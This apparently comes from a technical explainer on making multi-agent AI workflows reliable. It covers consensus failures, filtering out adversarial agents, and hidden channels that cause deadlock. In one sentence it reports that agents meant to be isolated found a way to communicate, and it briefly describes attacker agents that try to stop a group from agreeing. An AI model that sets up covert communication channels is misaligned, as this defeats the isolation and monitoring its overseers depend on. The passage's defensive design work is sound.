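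Many failures to agree have nothing to do with either theorem. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), groups of 4 to 16 agents tried to agree on a number that one of them had started with. No agent was faulty, and every message arrived in the same round. The rule "choose the smallest number" would have produced agreement after one exchange. Yet only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded, and most failures occurred because the agents ran out of time. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, compared with 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. Both models are small, and this kind of failure may well disappear with stronger ones.

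Ordinary software can already prevent much of this disagreement. Anand and Pappas tested 15 honest agents, using a small Llama model, alongside agents that tried to stop them from agreeing. In one test with two such attackers, the group agreed in 1 of 10 trials. It agreed in all 10 when software removed the two highest and two lowest proposals in each round before passing the rest to the model. The attackers always proposed extreme values, which this filter removes, so a subtler attack might still succeed. For a decision such as a payment, it is safer to let agents make proposals and have a database or an established consensus protocol record the result.

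### Channels missing from the model

A proof that a workflow is free from deadlock covers only the channels in the model. Suppose the flight agent locks a shared spreadsheet and waits for a message from the hotel agent, which has to write to the spreadsheet before it can send that message. Neither can continue. If the model leaves out the spreadsheet, the system hangs even though the proof is correct.

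Caches and the databases behind tools can also carry information between agents. So can a shared limit on the number of tool calls, because one agent can use it up and make another agent's call fail. Designers can't assume that agents will use only the intended channels. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate.

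The reviewer should list everything that one agent can change and another can observe, starting from the permissions in the running system instead of the design. The developer can then block each unplanned channel or add it to the model. If nobody knows how agents might use a channel, the model can include a shared variable that any agent may read or change at any time. A safety property that still holds in this model doesn't depend on the agents not using that channel. If the channel can also make agents wait, as the spreadsheet does, the model must also include the channel's lock.
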